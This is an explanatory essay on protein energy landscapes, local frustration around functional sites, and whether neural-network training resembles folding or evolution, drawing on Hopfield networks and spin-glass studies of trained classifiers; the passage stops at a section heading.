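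*A Method for Assessing the Robustness of Protein Structures* also mentions the hypothesis that Top7's complex folding comes from its non-natural topology, the way the chain winds through the structure. *Funneling and frustration in the energy landscapes* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2013) investigated this by simulating Top7 and two other designed proteins with two kinds of model. One was a perfectly funneled Gō model, and the other gave non-native contacts realistic energies. Complications that appear even in the Gō model come from the protein's shape, while those that appear only in the second model come from conflict among the energies. Non-natural topology is unlikely to be the whole explanation for designed proteins in general, because Di-III_14, a small designed protein whose fold resembles a natural one, also folds by a more complex pathway than its designers first assumed, according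 to *Evolution, folding, and design of TIM barrels and related proteins*.

Top7 suggests that the funnel and cooperative folding may have different origins. Optimising stability was enough to produce a chain that folds to its native state, but the chain passes through intermediates. Q might still describe Top7's overall progress, as it located the transition state of the designed protein α3D, but a single barrier and folding rate would not describe its kinetics.

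### Ancestral proteins

Reconstructed ancestral proteins show what evolution has preserved. Tzul, Vasilchuk and Makhatadze (2017) studied 15 thioredoxins, proteins that transfer electrons in all known organisms. Eight came from living species, and seven were extinct forms, some more than four billion years old, whose sequences researchers had inferred from modern ones. According to RPI, the team's university, the modern proteins folded at the same rate but unfolded at different rates, and the extinct ones unfolded even more slowly. One thioredoxin took seven seconds to unfold and another took six hours, about 3,000 times as long.

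Makhatadze sees this as confirmation of minimal frustration, which he takes to mean that related proteins share one efficient way of folding and differ mainly in how long they stay folded. But a constant folding rate doesn't require selection for speed. *Selection for Protein Kinetic Stability Connects Denaturation Temperatures to Organismal Temperatures* proposes that evolution selected slow unfolding. In the scenario it considers reasonable for thioredoxins, the transition state has little structure, so mutations that stabilize the native state raise the barrier to unfolding but hardly change the barrier to folding. Unfolding therefore slows while the folding rate stays about the same.

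Thioredoxin could also fold much faster than it does. *Acceleration of protein folding by four orders of magnitude* describes a variant that folds about 10,000 times faster because one proline is replaced with alanine. In the native state, the peptide bond before this proline must be in the rarer cis form. The replacement allows the common trans form and hardly disturbs the overall structure, but it almost completely destroys the protein's ability to transfer electrons. Natural selection seems to have kept the proline for its role in function, even though it makes folding very slow.

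A different set of reconstructed ancestral proteins gives some support to the by-product explanation. Hart and colleagues (2014; abstract reproduced on Proteopedia) found that melting temperature changed smoothly along each lineage while the physical basis of stability kept fluctuating. Selection apparently controlled how stable the proteins were but not what made them stable.

### How common are smooth folders?

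The abundance explanation assigns the smallest role to selection. In *Protein Folding Absent Selection*, LaBean, Butt and colleagues (2011) made libraries of random chains, each 71 amino acids long, with about the same average composition as natural proteins. They found that compact shapes, helices or strands, and cooperative unfolding were common. Their optical methods measure how much regular structure a chain contains and how exposed certain amino acids are, but can't easily distinguish one fixed structure from a shifting collection of compact ones. Baker states that almost all random sequences fail to fold into a unique structure. The results therefore suggest that compactness and fairly cooperative unfolding didn't have to evolve, but they are weak evidence that funnels are common.

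Baker's laboratory provided better evidence by randomising large parts of small natural proteins and keeping the variants that still folded. These variants were almost always less stable than the natural proteins, but about as many folded faster as folded slower. If speed depended mainly on stability, most should have folded slower. These results fit the abundance explanation better than the by-product one, though the variants' backbone structures also came from evolution.

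Some structures are also much easier to find than others. A structure's designability is the number of sequences that have it as their unique lowest-energy conformation. Yan and Wang simulated the evolution of 27-unit lattice chains, letting both sequence and structure change, and rewarded both stability and Λ. The average designability was 0.61 for structures picked at random, 6.1 for structures picked with their designability taken into account, and 18.7 for evolved structures. If 6.1 is roughly what random mutation would produce without selection, abundance accounts for a factor of ten and selection for a further factor of three. Evolved sequences also folded faster than random ones, but because the simulation rewarded ease of folding as well as stability, we can't tell whether selection for stability alone would have achieved this.

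Wolynes argued in 1996 that funneled sequences are easier to find for symmetric structures. A rough calculation shows how symmetry can help. Suppose a structure has 60 contacts with independent random energies, each with a standard deviation of 1. The total energy then has a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7. If the structure instead consists of three identical parts with identical sequences, each part has 20 contacts and the total is three times the energy of one part, so its standard deviation is 3√20, or about 13.4. This raises the share of random sequences with an energy at least 23 units below the mean from 0.1 per cent to about 4 per cent. Very high energies also become more common, but selection discards those sequences. Symmetric structures also need less information to specify, which connects this argument with simplicity bias, the tendency of some processes to produce simple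 outputs.

Funneled sequences must be either fairly common or reachable through a series of small improvements, because evolution couldn't have found them by blind search. Baker estimates that there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids and that evolution has sampled far fewer than 10²⁰ proteins. A simulation from 2025, *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences*, illustrates the second possibility. It began with mostly disordered chains of 24 amino acids and applied weak selection. Favourable mutations gradually added contacts until simple folds such as hairpins appeared, and these later became more stable. The simulation used a structure predictor's confidence as its measure of stability and didn't measure folding rates.

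Each of the three explanations can account for part of the evidence. Natural proteins don't seem to be optimised for speed, and stability alone appears to produce much of the funnel, especially on backbones that many sequences can fit. Direct selection is most plausible for cooperative folding, where Top7 differs most from natural proteins. A better test would compare many natural and designed proteins of the same length, topology and stability. If the designed ones had more folding phases, only direct selection would explain the difference. To distinguish the by-product explanation from the abundance explanation, researchers would need the folding rates of barely stable proteins from random libraries.

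Newer designs could supply many of the proteins for such a test, especially now that machine learning has made design much easier. A 2026 review, *How far can you go?*, describes stable, soluble designed proteins with topologies absent from current structure databases. But we can't tell from a protein's stability or solubility how many phases it folds in, so these designs don't yet show whether Top7 is typical of proteins that didn't evolve.

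## The frustration that evolution leaves in place

A funneled landscape requires a strong overall bias toward the native state, but not every contact has to contribute to it. Even in a fully folded protein, some amino acids are poorly matched to their neighbours. These conflicts may be accidents that selection didn't remove because they were harmless, or the protein's function may depend on them. Their locations give a first clue to which explanation is right, because accidents should be scattered more or less at random.

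### Scoring a single contact

The ratio T_f/T_g describes a whole protein. Ferreiro, Hegler and colleagues (2007), in *Localizing frustration in native proteins and protein assemblies*, adapted the idea to one native contact at a time. They replaced the two amino acids in the contact with a random pair, drawn according to how common each kind is in that protein, and recalculated the protein's energy with a simplified physical model. They made 1,000 such replacements, called decoys, and compared the native energy with theirs:

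frustration index = (mean decoy energy − native energy) / standard deviation of the decoy energies.

A positive index means that the native pair stabilises the protein more than an average pair would in the same place. (Guzovsky, Schafer and colleagues (2018), in *Localization of Energetic Frustration in Proteins*, print the difference the other way round, which doesn't fit their own cut-offs if lower energies are more stable.) A contact is minimally frustrated if its index is at least 0.78, highly frustrated if it is below −1, and neutral in between. Three invented contacts, with energies in arbitrary units, show how this works:

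| Contact | Native energy | Mean of decoys | Standard deviation | Index | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two oily amino acids in the core | −3.0 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | Minimally frustrated |
| A mixed pair near the surface | −0.9 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Neutral |
| Two positive charges on the surface | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 | −1.5 | Highly frustrated |

If the decoy energies follow a bell curve, about 93 per cent of the alternative pairs would stabilise the protein more than the two positive charges do.

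The upper cut-off comes from the condition for a funnel. In Guzovsky and colleagues' version, the index must exceed (T_f/T_g) × √(S/k), where S is the entropy lost when the contact forms. With T_f/T_g at its minimum of 1 and S at 0.6k, the cut-off is about 0.77. Raising T_f/T_g to 1.6 would raise the cut-off to about 1.24, but Ferreiro and colleagues report that using this ratio changed their results only mildly.

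The mutational index described so far compares the native pair of amino acids with other pairs that could have evolved there. A second version, the configurational index, also randomises how far apart the two amino acids are and how deeply they are buried. Its decoys resemble the contacts a chain might make in other compact shapes as it folds.

Neither index is rigorous, because the theory of minimal frustration strictly applies only to a whole folding unit and there is no unique way to divide a protein's energy among its contacts. In their 2013 review, Ferreiro and colleagues concede that purists in statistical mechanics could severely criticise a local version of the theory. An inaccurate energy model can also make a protein appear frustrated where it isn't.

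### Where the conflicts are

Ferreiro and colleagues' 2007 survey covered 314 single-chain protein domains. About 40 per cent of the contacts were minimally frustrated, 50 per cent neutral and 10 per cent highly frustrated, whatever the size of the protein. Contacts that act through a water molecule were highly frustrated about twice as often as direct ones (13 per cent compared with 6 per cent).

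For comparison, if the energies of random pairs followed a bell curve, 22 per cent of the pairs would count as minimally frustrated and 16 per cent as highly frustrated. By this rough estimate, natural proteins have nearly twice as many strongly favourable contacts as expected by chance, but still more than half as many bad ones. Selection seems to have produced the funnel more by adding good contacts than by removing bad ones.

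Minimally frustrated contacts form a connected network through the protein's interior, while highly frustrated ones cluster on the surface. In a set of two-protein complexes, these clusters tended to lie near the amino acids that touch the partner protein. Binding made about 25 per cent of the contacts near the binding site less frustrated and about 7 per cent more frustrated. The typical improvement was about 1.5 units, enough to take the two positive charges in the table from −1.5 to a neutral 0.

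Some clusters lay far from the known binding site. Ferreiro and colleagues suggest that these may bind other partners or help the protein change shape. They may be right, but the suggestion is hard to disprove because there could always be an undiscovered partner. The average over many complexes is therefore better evidence than any single cluster.

### Why function conflicts with folding

A protein surface that binds a partner has to match that partner, which limits the amino acids it can contain. Those amino acids may match one another poorly when the protein is alone. Parra and colleagues give the example of NFκB, a protein that switches on immune genes by wrapping around DNA. The parts that bind the DNA are positively charged, so they repel each other until the negatively charged DNA comes between them.

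Enzymes are similarly constrained, because they have to hold particular chemical groups close together whether or not those groups attract each other. Mutations in an active site often make an enzyme more stable but less active, while mutations elsewhere usually make it less stable. If a protein switches between two shapes, both must have nearly the same energy, so the sequence can't strongly favour either.

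Designing an enzyme only for stability can eliminate its activity. *Frustration, dynamics and catalysis* (Parra and Ferreiro, 2025) describes a redesign of TEV protease, an enzyme that cuts other proteins. Researchers gave the enzyme's backbone to ProteinMPNN, a machine-learning program that proposes sequences to fit a structure. When the program was free to change every amino acid, it produced proteins that were more stable and easier to make but had no catalytic activity. To keep the activity, the researchers had to preserve the catalytic amino acids and at least half of the most conserved positions. Some of the resulting enzymes were up to 26 times as efficient as the natural one, so the natural sequence was not the best possible for function either.

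### Enzymes and their relatives

In *Local frustration around enzyme active sites*, Freiberger, Guzovsky and colleagues (2019) calculated the index for 907 enzymes whose catalytic amino acids were known from experiments. Highly frustrated contacts were more common than average around these amino acids, and minimally frustrated ones were less common. Randomly chosen amino acids did not show this pattern. Both buried and exposed catalytic amino acids did, so it was not a side effect of active sites lying near the surface.

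The pattern was weaker in some types of enzyme, and it largely disappeared when measured with the configurational index. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that the conflict comes mainly from which amino acids are at the site, and less from how they are arranged. This fits the functional explanation, since catalysis requires particular chemical groups.

If function requires the conflict, related enzymes should share it. In class A β-lactamases, which bacteria use to destroy antibiotics, three of the six catalytic amino acids were highly frustrated throughout the family. Five other positions were consistently frustrated, and earlier experiments had linked most of them to activity, substrate binding or antibiotic resistance. In the aldolases, which split a sugar, four of the seven catalytic amino acids were highly frustrated throughout the family.

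Freiberger and colleagues also report that frustration is more conserved than sequence. Part of this difference may be an artifact of comparing three classes of frustration with twenty amino acids. Replacing one amino acid with a similar one changes the sequence but often leaves the class unchanged.

Haemoglobin, one of the globin family of oxygen-binding proteins, has two α chains and two β chains. Parra and colleagues found no conserved highly frustrated positions when they compared all the α and β chains together. When they compared each type separately, they found 12 such positions in the α chains and 8 in the β chains. Only two are common to both types, and most of the positions are involved in binding between the chains. At one position, reconstructed ancestral globins have a highly frustrated lysine, while myoglobin, which works as a single chain, has a minimally frustrated leucine.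 The frustration apparently disappeared once the protein no longer needed that position for binding.

### Changing shape

In allostery, something that binds at one site on a protein controls another site, which usually requires part of the protein to move. Parra and colleagues cite a survey of proteins with two known shapes, in which the regions that differed between the shapes had more highly frustrated contacts than the rest. In thrombin, a blood-clotting enzyme, the frustrated regions match the parts that move over microseconds to milliseconds, but not those that move within nanoseconds. Catalysis depends on the slower motions. Frustration isn't the only way allostery can arise, because a symmetrical assembly of several chains can also have two packings with nearly equal energy.

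*Local frustration determines loop opening during the catalytic cycle of an oxidoreductase* (Stelzl, Mavridou and colleagues, 2020) traces one functional motion, the opening of a short loop, to a single conflict. The loop is in a domain of DsbD, a bacterial protein that passes electrons to other proteins. The domain's active site has two sulphur-containing amino acids. Their sulphur atoms are separate when the domain carries electrons and bonded to each other after it has given the electrons away. The loop covers the site, with the ring of one amino acid, phenylalanine 70, lying over the sulphur atoms, and it has to open before a partner protein can react.

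In simulations of the electron-carrying form totalling one microsecond, the ring stayed in one position and the loop never opened. In the other form, the sulphur–sulphur bond made two positions about equally favourable for the ring, which kept switching between them. This loosened the loop, which sometimes opened without a partner present. The difference suits the domain's function, since the loop keeps the electrons from going to the wrong molecule but lets a partner in when the domain has to pick up new ones. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measurements, which detect atomic motion, also showed a difference between the two forms, but the openings were too rare to change the main NMR measure of flexibility. The evidence for the openings therefore comes mostly from the simulations.

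### Is all of it useful?

Nimkar, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a protein needs its frustrated regions in *Redesign of energetically frustrated regions rescues function in defective T4 clamp loaders*. The clamp loader of the T4 virus places a ring around DNA so that the virus can copy it quickly. They used ProteinMPNN to redesign three frustrated segments of the clamp loader and measured how well viruses with the new sequences multiplied.

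One segment is a hinge that bends when the clamp loader becomes active. Redesigning the hinge to fit either the active or the inactive shape typically cut the virus's multiplication about 30-fold. In a virus already weakened by a mutation elsewhere, about 55 per cent of the designs for the active shape improved growth, while most designs for the inactive shape made it worse. Nimkar and colleagues infer that the natural hinge keeps the two shapes in balance and that the mutation had shifted the balance toward the inactive one.

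For a frustrated helix, by contrast, about 18 per cent of the designs based on the active shape worked better than the natural sequence, so at least some of the frustration there seems unnecessary under laboratory conditions. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of frustration, because each design could change about a dozen amino acids at once and ProteinMPNN doesn't calculate frustration.

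Other recent papers also argue against treating high frustration as a universal sign of function. *Decoding the allosteric grammar of protein kinases* (2026) finds that the catalytic sites of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, lie in minimally frustrated regions and their allosteric sites in neutral ones. *Explainable AI reveals the allosteric blind spot in protein-ligand binding predictions* (2026) also finds mostly neutral contacts at allosteric sites, with or without a bound molecule. These results may be compatible with the survey of proteins with two shapes, since a regulator need not bind to the part that moves.

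### What Q leaves out

Q gives every native contact the same weight, which works for folding because the bottleneck depends on many contacts at once. Ferreiro and colleagues think the connected network of favourable contacts explains why models with no frustration can answer many questions about folding. But function may depend on just a few contacts. In a protein with 250 native contacts, a motion that breaks six of them lowers Q from 1 to 0.976. Breaking six contacts at a loose end of the chain would lower Q by the same amount, even if they had nothing to do with function.

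The DsbD domain is an even clearer case. Crystal structures of its two forms differ by less than 0.15 ångströms on average, so they have practically the same Q. Q therefore can't show that the loop opens on its own in only one of them.

Frustration that helps a protein function can also affect how it folds. Im7, a small bacterial protein that neutralises a toxin, has two highly frustrated tyrosines that help it bind the toxin. According to Parra and colleagues, these tyrosines also cause a folding intermediate held together partly by non-native contacts.

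One reply is that local frustration can also be mapped and summarised. Marking which 25 of 250 native contacts are highly frustrated takes about 114 bits, while listing all 250 contacts takes roughly 1,400. The web tool FrustraEvo makes a shared map for a protein family, and in Im7's family it identifies the same two tyrosines. Such maps can also be combined with Q. Parra and colleagues describe a simulation of IκBα, a protein that binds NFκB, in which researchers tracked the frustration of individual amino acids as Q rose. They sorted the amino acids that changed most into seven groups, and six of these changed sharply at one of two folding transitions. Some amino acids became more frustrated as the protein folded because they bind NFκB, which was absent from the simulation.

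Cao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SF-Cluster*, compared frustration maps with experiments. In eight sets of mutation data, the most frustrated amino acids were on average 3.3 times as common at functional sites as expected by chance. The excess was significant in five sets but absent for calmodulin, a calcium-binding protein. In four other proteins, the method identified 62.5 per cent of the amino acids that NMR had shown to switch between two states. It gave almost no information about how much time the proteins spent in each state (correlation 0.06).

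Reducing a map to one score per amino acid can also hide important information. An amino acid with both very good and very bad contacts may come out as neutral, as happened with two of the catalytic amino acids in β-lactamases. The standard calculation leaves out metal ions and other bound molecules, so a calcium-binding site can look highly frustrated because the calcium is missing. Guzovsky and colleagues therefore leave the interpretation of a map to people who know the protein.

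## What would have to correspond in a trained network

A protein chain folds in microseconds to minutes, while evolution alters its sequence over many generations. A neural network also changes on two timescales. The activity of its neurons changes as it processes an input, usually in well under a second, and its weights change during training, which can take months. Researchers have compared folding both to processing an input and to training, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse.

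### Training as folding and training as evolution

If training is like folding, the weights move over the loss landscape as a chain moves over its energy landscape. *Doing the impossible* (Hodas and Stinis, 2018) uses this analogy in suggesting that training follows a locally funnel-like landscape. If training is like evolution, the weights correspond to the sequence, and processing an input corresponds to folding. *Neural Networks as Spin Models* (Barney, Winer and Galitski, 2024) takes this view, treating neurons as spins and weights as the couplings between them. *Physics and Complexity* (Sherrington, 2009) describes memory networks in the same way: "retrieval is motion on a landscape, learning is the sculpture of the landscape".

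| In a protein | Training as folding | Training as evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Architecture and training data | Weights |
| Conformation | One setting of all the weights | Activity of all the neurons at one moment |
| Energy | Loss | An energy of the activity, if there is one |
| Native state | Weights at the end of training | Activity that gives the right output |
| Q | Similarity to the final weights | Similarity to that activity |
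| Temperature | Randomness in the training steps | Randomness in the neurons' activity |
| Selection | Designers' choice of architecture and data | Training |

Training as folding concerns how easily training finds a solution, which is separate from how briefly the solution can be described. Suppose a network learns to match a million images to randomly assigned labels, with ten possible labels for each image. The loss might fall smoothly to zero, but any full description of what the network has learned must include the labels, which take about 3.3 million bits. Conversely, a very simple computation could lie in a narrow hole in a flat loss landscape, where training would almost never find it. The loss landscape can still affect compressibility indirectly, by making some solutions easier to reach than others. But whether a computation is compressible depends on what the finished network does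 with its inputs, and only training as evolution includes that.

### The Hopfield network

In a network that the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982, processing an input really is motion down an energy landscape. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, derives its main properties. Each of N neurons has a value s of +1 (firing) or −1 (silent). Every two neurons i and j have a coupling Jᵢⱼ, which is positive if their energy is lower when they match and negative if it is lower when they differ. The total energy is

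E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum covers every i and j that are different, and the ½ keeps each pair from counting twice. With random couplings, this is the energy of a spin glass.

The network updates one neuron at a time. It adds up the influences of the other neurons on neuron i, hᵢ = Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ, and sets sᵢ to the sign of the total. If the neuron flips, the energy changes by 2sᵢhᵢ, where sᵢ is the old value. This change is always negative, because a neuron flips only when sᵢ and hᵢ have opposite signs. The energy therefore falls until no more neurons flip. The proof works only if the couplings are symmetric, meaning that neuron i affects neuron j as much as j affects i.

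A stored memory is a pattern ξ of N values, each +1 or −1. To store several patterns, Hopfield used a rule that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. It raises the coupling between two neurons for each pattern in which they match and lowers it for each pattern in which they differ:

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₐ ξᵢᵃ ξⱼᵃ,

where a numbers the patterns. The overlap between the network's present state and pattern a is

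mₐ = (1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢᵃ sᵢ.

It is 1 when every neuron matches the pattern and close to 0 when the state is unrelated to it. Putting these couplings into the energy gives, apart from a constant,

E = −(N/2) Σₐ mₐ².

The overlap plays the part of Q, and the energy falls as it rises. With only one stored pattern, the energy depends on nothing but the overlap, and the pattern satisfies every coupling. The result is a perfect funnel, much like a Gō model. (Unlike a protein, the network also has a mirror-image minimum, in which every neuron has the opposite value.)

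Dehghani simulated a network of 400 neurons with 18 random patterns. The run started from one of the patterns with 28 per cent of the neurons flipped. As the overlap with that pattern rose from 0.44 to 1, the pattern's term in the energy fell from about −39 to −200. More than 10¹⁰¹ states have an overlap of 0.44 with a given pattern, so the overlap discards almost everything about the state, just as Q does for a protein.

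This network is also an example of a compressible computation. Writing out its 79,800 couplings separately takes about 340,000 bits, since each has one of 19 possible values. The 18 patterns determine all the couplings and take only 7,200 bits. They serve the same purpose as a protein's contact map.

### How recall breaks down

The stored patterns interfere with one another because two neurons may match in one pattern and differ in another. When the network is in a stored pattern, that pattern pushes each neuron toward its correct value with a strength of 1. The other patterns add random crosstalk with a variance of about α, the number of patterns per neuron. At α = 0.138, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.37, so at first it would overpower the correct push in only about 0.4 per cent of the neurons. But each wrong neuron adds to the crosstalk on the others, and just above this load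 the errors cause more errors until recall fails.

The stored patterns stop being the lowest-energy states well before that, at about 0.051 patterns per neuron according to *High-Capacity Quantum Associative Memories* (2015). Between 0.051 and 0.138, the lowest-energy states are spin-glass states, but the network can still recover a stored pattern from a cue close enough to it. Above 0.138, only spin-glass states remain, and they have almost no overlap with any stored pattern. For 400 neurons, these limits correspond to about 20 and 55 patterns, although the changes are less sharp in such a small network.

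The limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron applies to Hebb's rule with random patterns in very large networks without noise, and Dehghani notes that other learning rules can store nearly one pattern per neuron. Even at low loads, the network can have unintended minima, such as a blend of three patterns that has an overlap of ½ with each. Parra and colleagues call such blends hallucinations and compare them to allosteric proteins that have several related structures.

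A 400-neuron network with 100 patterns is far beyond capacity, yet a list of those patterns still determines every coupling in only 40,000 bits. The overlap between a cue and the patterns no longer predicts where the cue leads, so the only way to find out is to run the network. Like the sequence of a frozen random chain, the list is short but doesn't remove the need for the computation.

### Processing without an energy

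Most modern networks, unlike Hopfield's, are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through a series of layers from input to output and don't return. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, also processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from other words, and a block that processes each word's information separately.

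Attention is closely related to Hopfield's idea. It compares a query from one word with keys from other words and blends those words' values, giving more weight to better matches. Dehghani shows that if the keys and values are identical, one attention step is exactly one update of a newer type of Hopfield network. But transformers normally learn separate keys and values, and they pass the result through a limited number of different layers instead of repeating one update until the activity settles.

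Finding an energy for the whole process has proved difficult. Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, looked for one that falls from layer to layer and only partly overcame the obstacles. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, point out that such energies usually require symmetric weights, a single attention head (most transformers run several in parallel) and changes in infinitely small steps. They relaxed the first two conditions somewhat, but only by restricting the weights in other ways.

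The lack of an energy is partly a design choice. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) builds transformer layers in which keys share weights with values, and queries with the attention output. With these and similar constraints, each part of a layer takes one step down an energy. At hundreds of millions of parameters, the constrained layers could match the performance of standard ones. But the energy differs from layer to layer and depends on the preceding words, so no single landscape leads from the input to the output.

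This difference isn't fatal, because a network can have a good order parameter without an energy. Metz and Theumann (2007), in *Period-two cycles in a feed-forward layered neural network model*, studied a network whose layers each store their own random patterns by Hebb's rule, with no feedback. Without noise, and with only Hebb's rule at work, their equations for the overlap m and the variance of the crosstalk Δ² reduce to

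m(next layer) = erf[m/(√2 Δ)],

Δ²(next layer) = α + (2/π) exp(−m²/Δ²),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows. These two numbers replace the states of all the neurons in a layer. At 0.1 patterns per neuron, an initial overlap of 0.44 grows to 0.84, 0.94 and 0.99 in the next three layers. At 0.3 patterns per neuron it rises to 0.58, then drops to 0.53 and 0.48 and eventually disappears. The capacity is about 0.269, nearly twice that of Hopfield's network, because there is no feedback to amplify the crosstalk.

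Overlaps can also describe networks with feedback but asymmetric couplings. *Pattern Storage, Bifurcations and Higher-Order Correlation Structure* (2017) notes that these networks have no energy function, but that Bernard Derrida and colleagues derived how the overlap evolves in a sparsely connected one. In all these examples, unlike in ordinary trained networks, the designers chose the patterns and wrote them into the weights, so they knew from the start which overlaps to measure.

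### No equilibrium and no single target

A folding protein near equilibrium visits its conformations repeatedly, and F(Q), T_f and T_g depend on how often it visits each one. A transformer applies each layer once to a given input, so it has no folding temperature or glass temperature in the original sense. Researchers could replace time with a large collection of inputs, group the inputs by the value of some variable in a middle layer, and measure how much the outputs still vary within each group. This would test whether states with the same value behave alike, as Best and colleagues did for Q.

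Tomihari and Karakida use another measure that doesn't require equilibrium, calculating how a small disturbance in the activity grows or shrinks when a network applies the same attention layer repeatedly. In the networks that performed best, disturbances on average neither grew nor shrank much. In a simple funnel, differences between starting points should disappear, so these networks probably don't work by settling into one fixed state. They may still have a short description of another kind.

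A more serious difference is that a typical protein has one native state, while a network needs a suitable output for every input. Hopfield's network can store many target patterns, but its description grows with each one. At capacity, the list of patterns takes about 0.138N² bits, which grows in proportion to the number of couplings, N²/2. If the patterns are random, the list can't be shortened. A network that has memorised many unrelated facts therefore can't have a very short complete description, however smoothly it retrieves them.

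That rules out describing a whole language model with one coordinate, but a few variables might still describe the network on a family of inputs that it processes in the same way, such as all additions of two numbers. The description would be short because it would reuse the same variables for every input in the family, and it would lose this advantage if each new input needed a new variable.

### Same outputs, different computations

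An ordinary loss depends on the network's outputs and not on how it computes them. In proteins, selection for stability alone seems to produce much of the funnel, but neural networks have no similar physical link between a good output and a simple way of reaching it. (Even in proteins the link is loose, as the extra folding phases of Top7 show.)

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove how loose the link can be in a very simple network. It multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W₁ to get the activity of a hidden layer, then multiplies that activity by W₂ to get the output:

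y = W₂W₁x.

For any invertible matrix A, changing W₁ to AW₁ and W₂ to W₂A⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because A⁻¹ cancels A. But it changes the hidden activities, sometimes drastically. In one example, the network correctly places items in a hierarchy even though the hidden activities for those items, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a similar gap in nonlinear networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The others learned to produce the same pictures through gradient descent. The Picbreeder networks had a fairly orderly internal structure, while the trained ones split single features into separate pieces and mixed unrelated features together.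 The result shows that a low loss is no evidence of an orderly computation, but these networks are tiny, and large models may not be equally disorderly.

An additional requirement on the network can make its internal computation less arbitrary. Braun and colleagues compared several such requirements and found that resistance to noise in the weights forced the hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task, while good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs did not.

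Sakata, Hukushima and Kaneko (2008), in *Funnel landscape and mutational robustness as a result of evolution*, found that noise was also decisive in a simulation that closely matches training as evolution. They let the couplings among 15 spins mutate and favoured those that made three target spins point the same way. The score ignored the other 12 spins and the route by which the targets lined up. The outcome depended on the temperature of the spins during evolution:

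| Temperature during evolution | Score | Frustration around the target spins | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Remains | Rugged, with many traps |
| Intermediate | Fairly high | Disappears | Funnel |
| High | Low | Remains | No adaptation to the target |

At low temperature, highly frustrated couplings could still score well, as long as the target had the lowest energy. More noise would often have knocked the spins out of such a target state, so only couplings that supported it more strongly did well. The funnels that evolved at intermediate temperature also tolerated more mutations. A follow-up, *A statistical-mechanical study of evolution of robustness in noisy environment* (2009), reports that some frustration can survive among the other spins, and compares this to a protein's funnel, which is rugged only far from the folded state.

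This difference between proteins and networks comes closest to ruling out the analogy. If training only lowered a loss on outputs, we would have no reason to expect it to remove internal conflict. Real training has other influences, including random steps and often a penalty on large weights, but experiments are needed to determine whether these are strong enough.

### What evidence would support the analogy

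For the analogy to hold, training would have to reduce conflict among a network's parts. A falling loss doesn't show this, as the low-temperature spins demonstrate, so researchers need a separate measure of conflict that doesn't require an energy. They could adapt the frustration index by replacing a component with random alternatives and checking how much better the trained component works with the rest of the network. They would also need to identify which pressure during training reduces conflict. If it is noise in the weights, training with less noise should leave more conflict.

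The trained network would also need a few variables that predict its behaviour on new inputs. Changing one of these variables inside the running network should change the output as predicted, since a variable can correlate with the output without affecting it. The description length has to include the instructions for computing the variables. Otherwise the final output would itself count as a simple description, because it predicts the output perfectly, even though computing it takes the entire network.

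Neither result should hold in suitable controls. The simplest control is an untrained network with random weights, which corresponds to a random chain. Another is a trained network with its weights shuffled, much as Jaafari and colleagues shuffled protein sequences. Researchers could test whether the task matters by training a network on random labels, and whether the training method matters by using a different method to reach the same outputs. If untrained networks had equally short descriptions, the simplicity would come from the architecture, as the abundance explanation suggests for proteins. If a trained network had a few good variables but as much conflict as the controls, its computation would be compressible for some reason other than minimal frustration.

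## Does training remove frustration?

An ordinary neural network has no energy function, so its frustration can't be measured directly, but researchers can define one. Barney and colleagues treated the neurons as spins and the weights as couplings in networks that recognise handwritten digits. They then calculated how the resulting model magnet would behave at different temperatures, using weights from successive stages of training.

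The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Every network had three hidden layers of 512 neurons. In one kind of network the neurons could only be +1 or −1, like spins, and in the other they took continuous values. After training, the binary networks misclassified about 2.7 per cent of new images and the continuous networks about 1.9 per cent.

### From glass to hidden order

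Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, and Barney and colleagues proved that the corresponding magnet is a layered spin glass. If all layers are the same size, the glass melts at

T_c = √[2C cos(π/(L + 2))],

where L is the number of sets of weights between layers, and C is the variance of the weights times the number of neurons in a layer. With four sets of weights and C = 1, T_c is about 1.32 (in units where k = 1).

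This formula describes the average random network, so it can't be used for a trained one. For a particular set of weights, Barney and colleagues used the Thouless–Anderson–Palmer equations, which relate the average value m of each spin to the averages of the spins it is coupled to. Just below the melting temperature these averages are small, and the equations reduce to

mᵢ = (1/T) Σ Jᵢⱼ mⱼ − (1/T²) mᵢ Σ Jᵢⱼ².

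The first term is the influence of the other spins. The second subtracts the part of that influence that spin i itself caused. At high temperatures the only solution is m = 0, meaning every spin points up as often as down. Other solutions appear on cooling, and we can tell the kind of order from how they appear. In a spin glass, a great many appear at almost the same temperature, whereas in a magnet with one preferred pattern, that pattern and its mirror image appear well before any others.

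Each solution corresponds to an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the couplings support one pattern of spins. With random weights, the eigenvalues formed a dense band that reached the melting point. After training, a few lay well outside the band. The gap between the two most extreme eigenvalues, relative to the typical spacing, rose sharply within the first few epochs (passes through the training images). When Barney and colleagues made the training steps 100 times smaller, the magnet stayed glassy for several epochs, and then the gap and the melting temperature began to rise at roughly the same time.

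The melting temperature then grew as a power of training time. The exponent fell at about the point where the networks stopped improving on new images, so the order seems to be connected with what they learned. Larger weights probably don't explain the rise. Doubling every coupling would double the melting temperature, but the largest sum of squared couplings on any one spin changed by at most 1.2 per cent.

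### How much conflict remains

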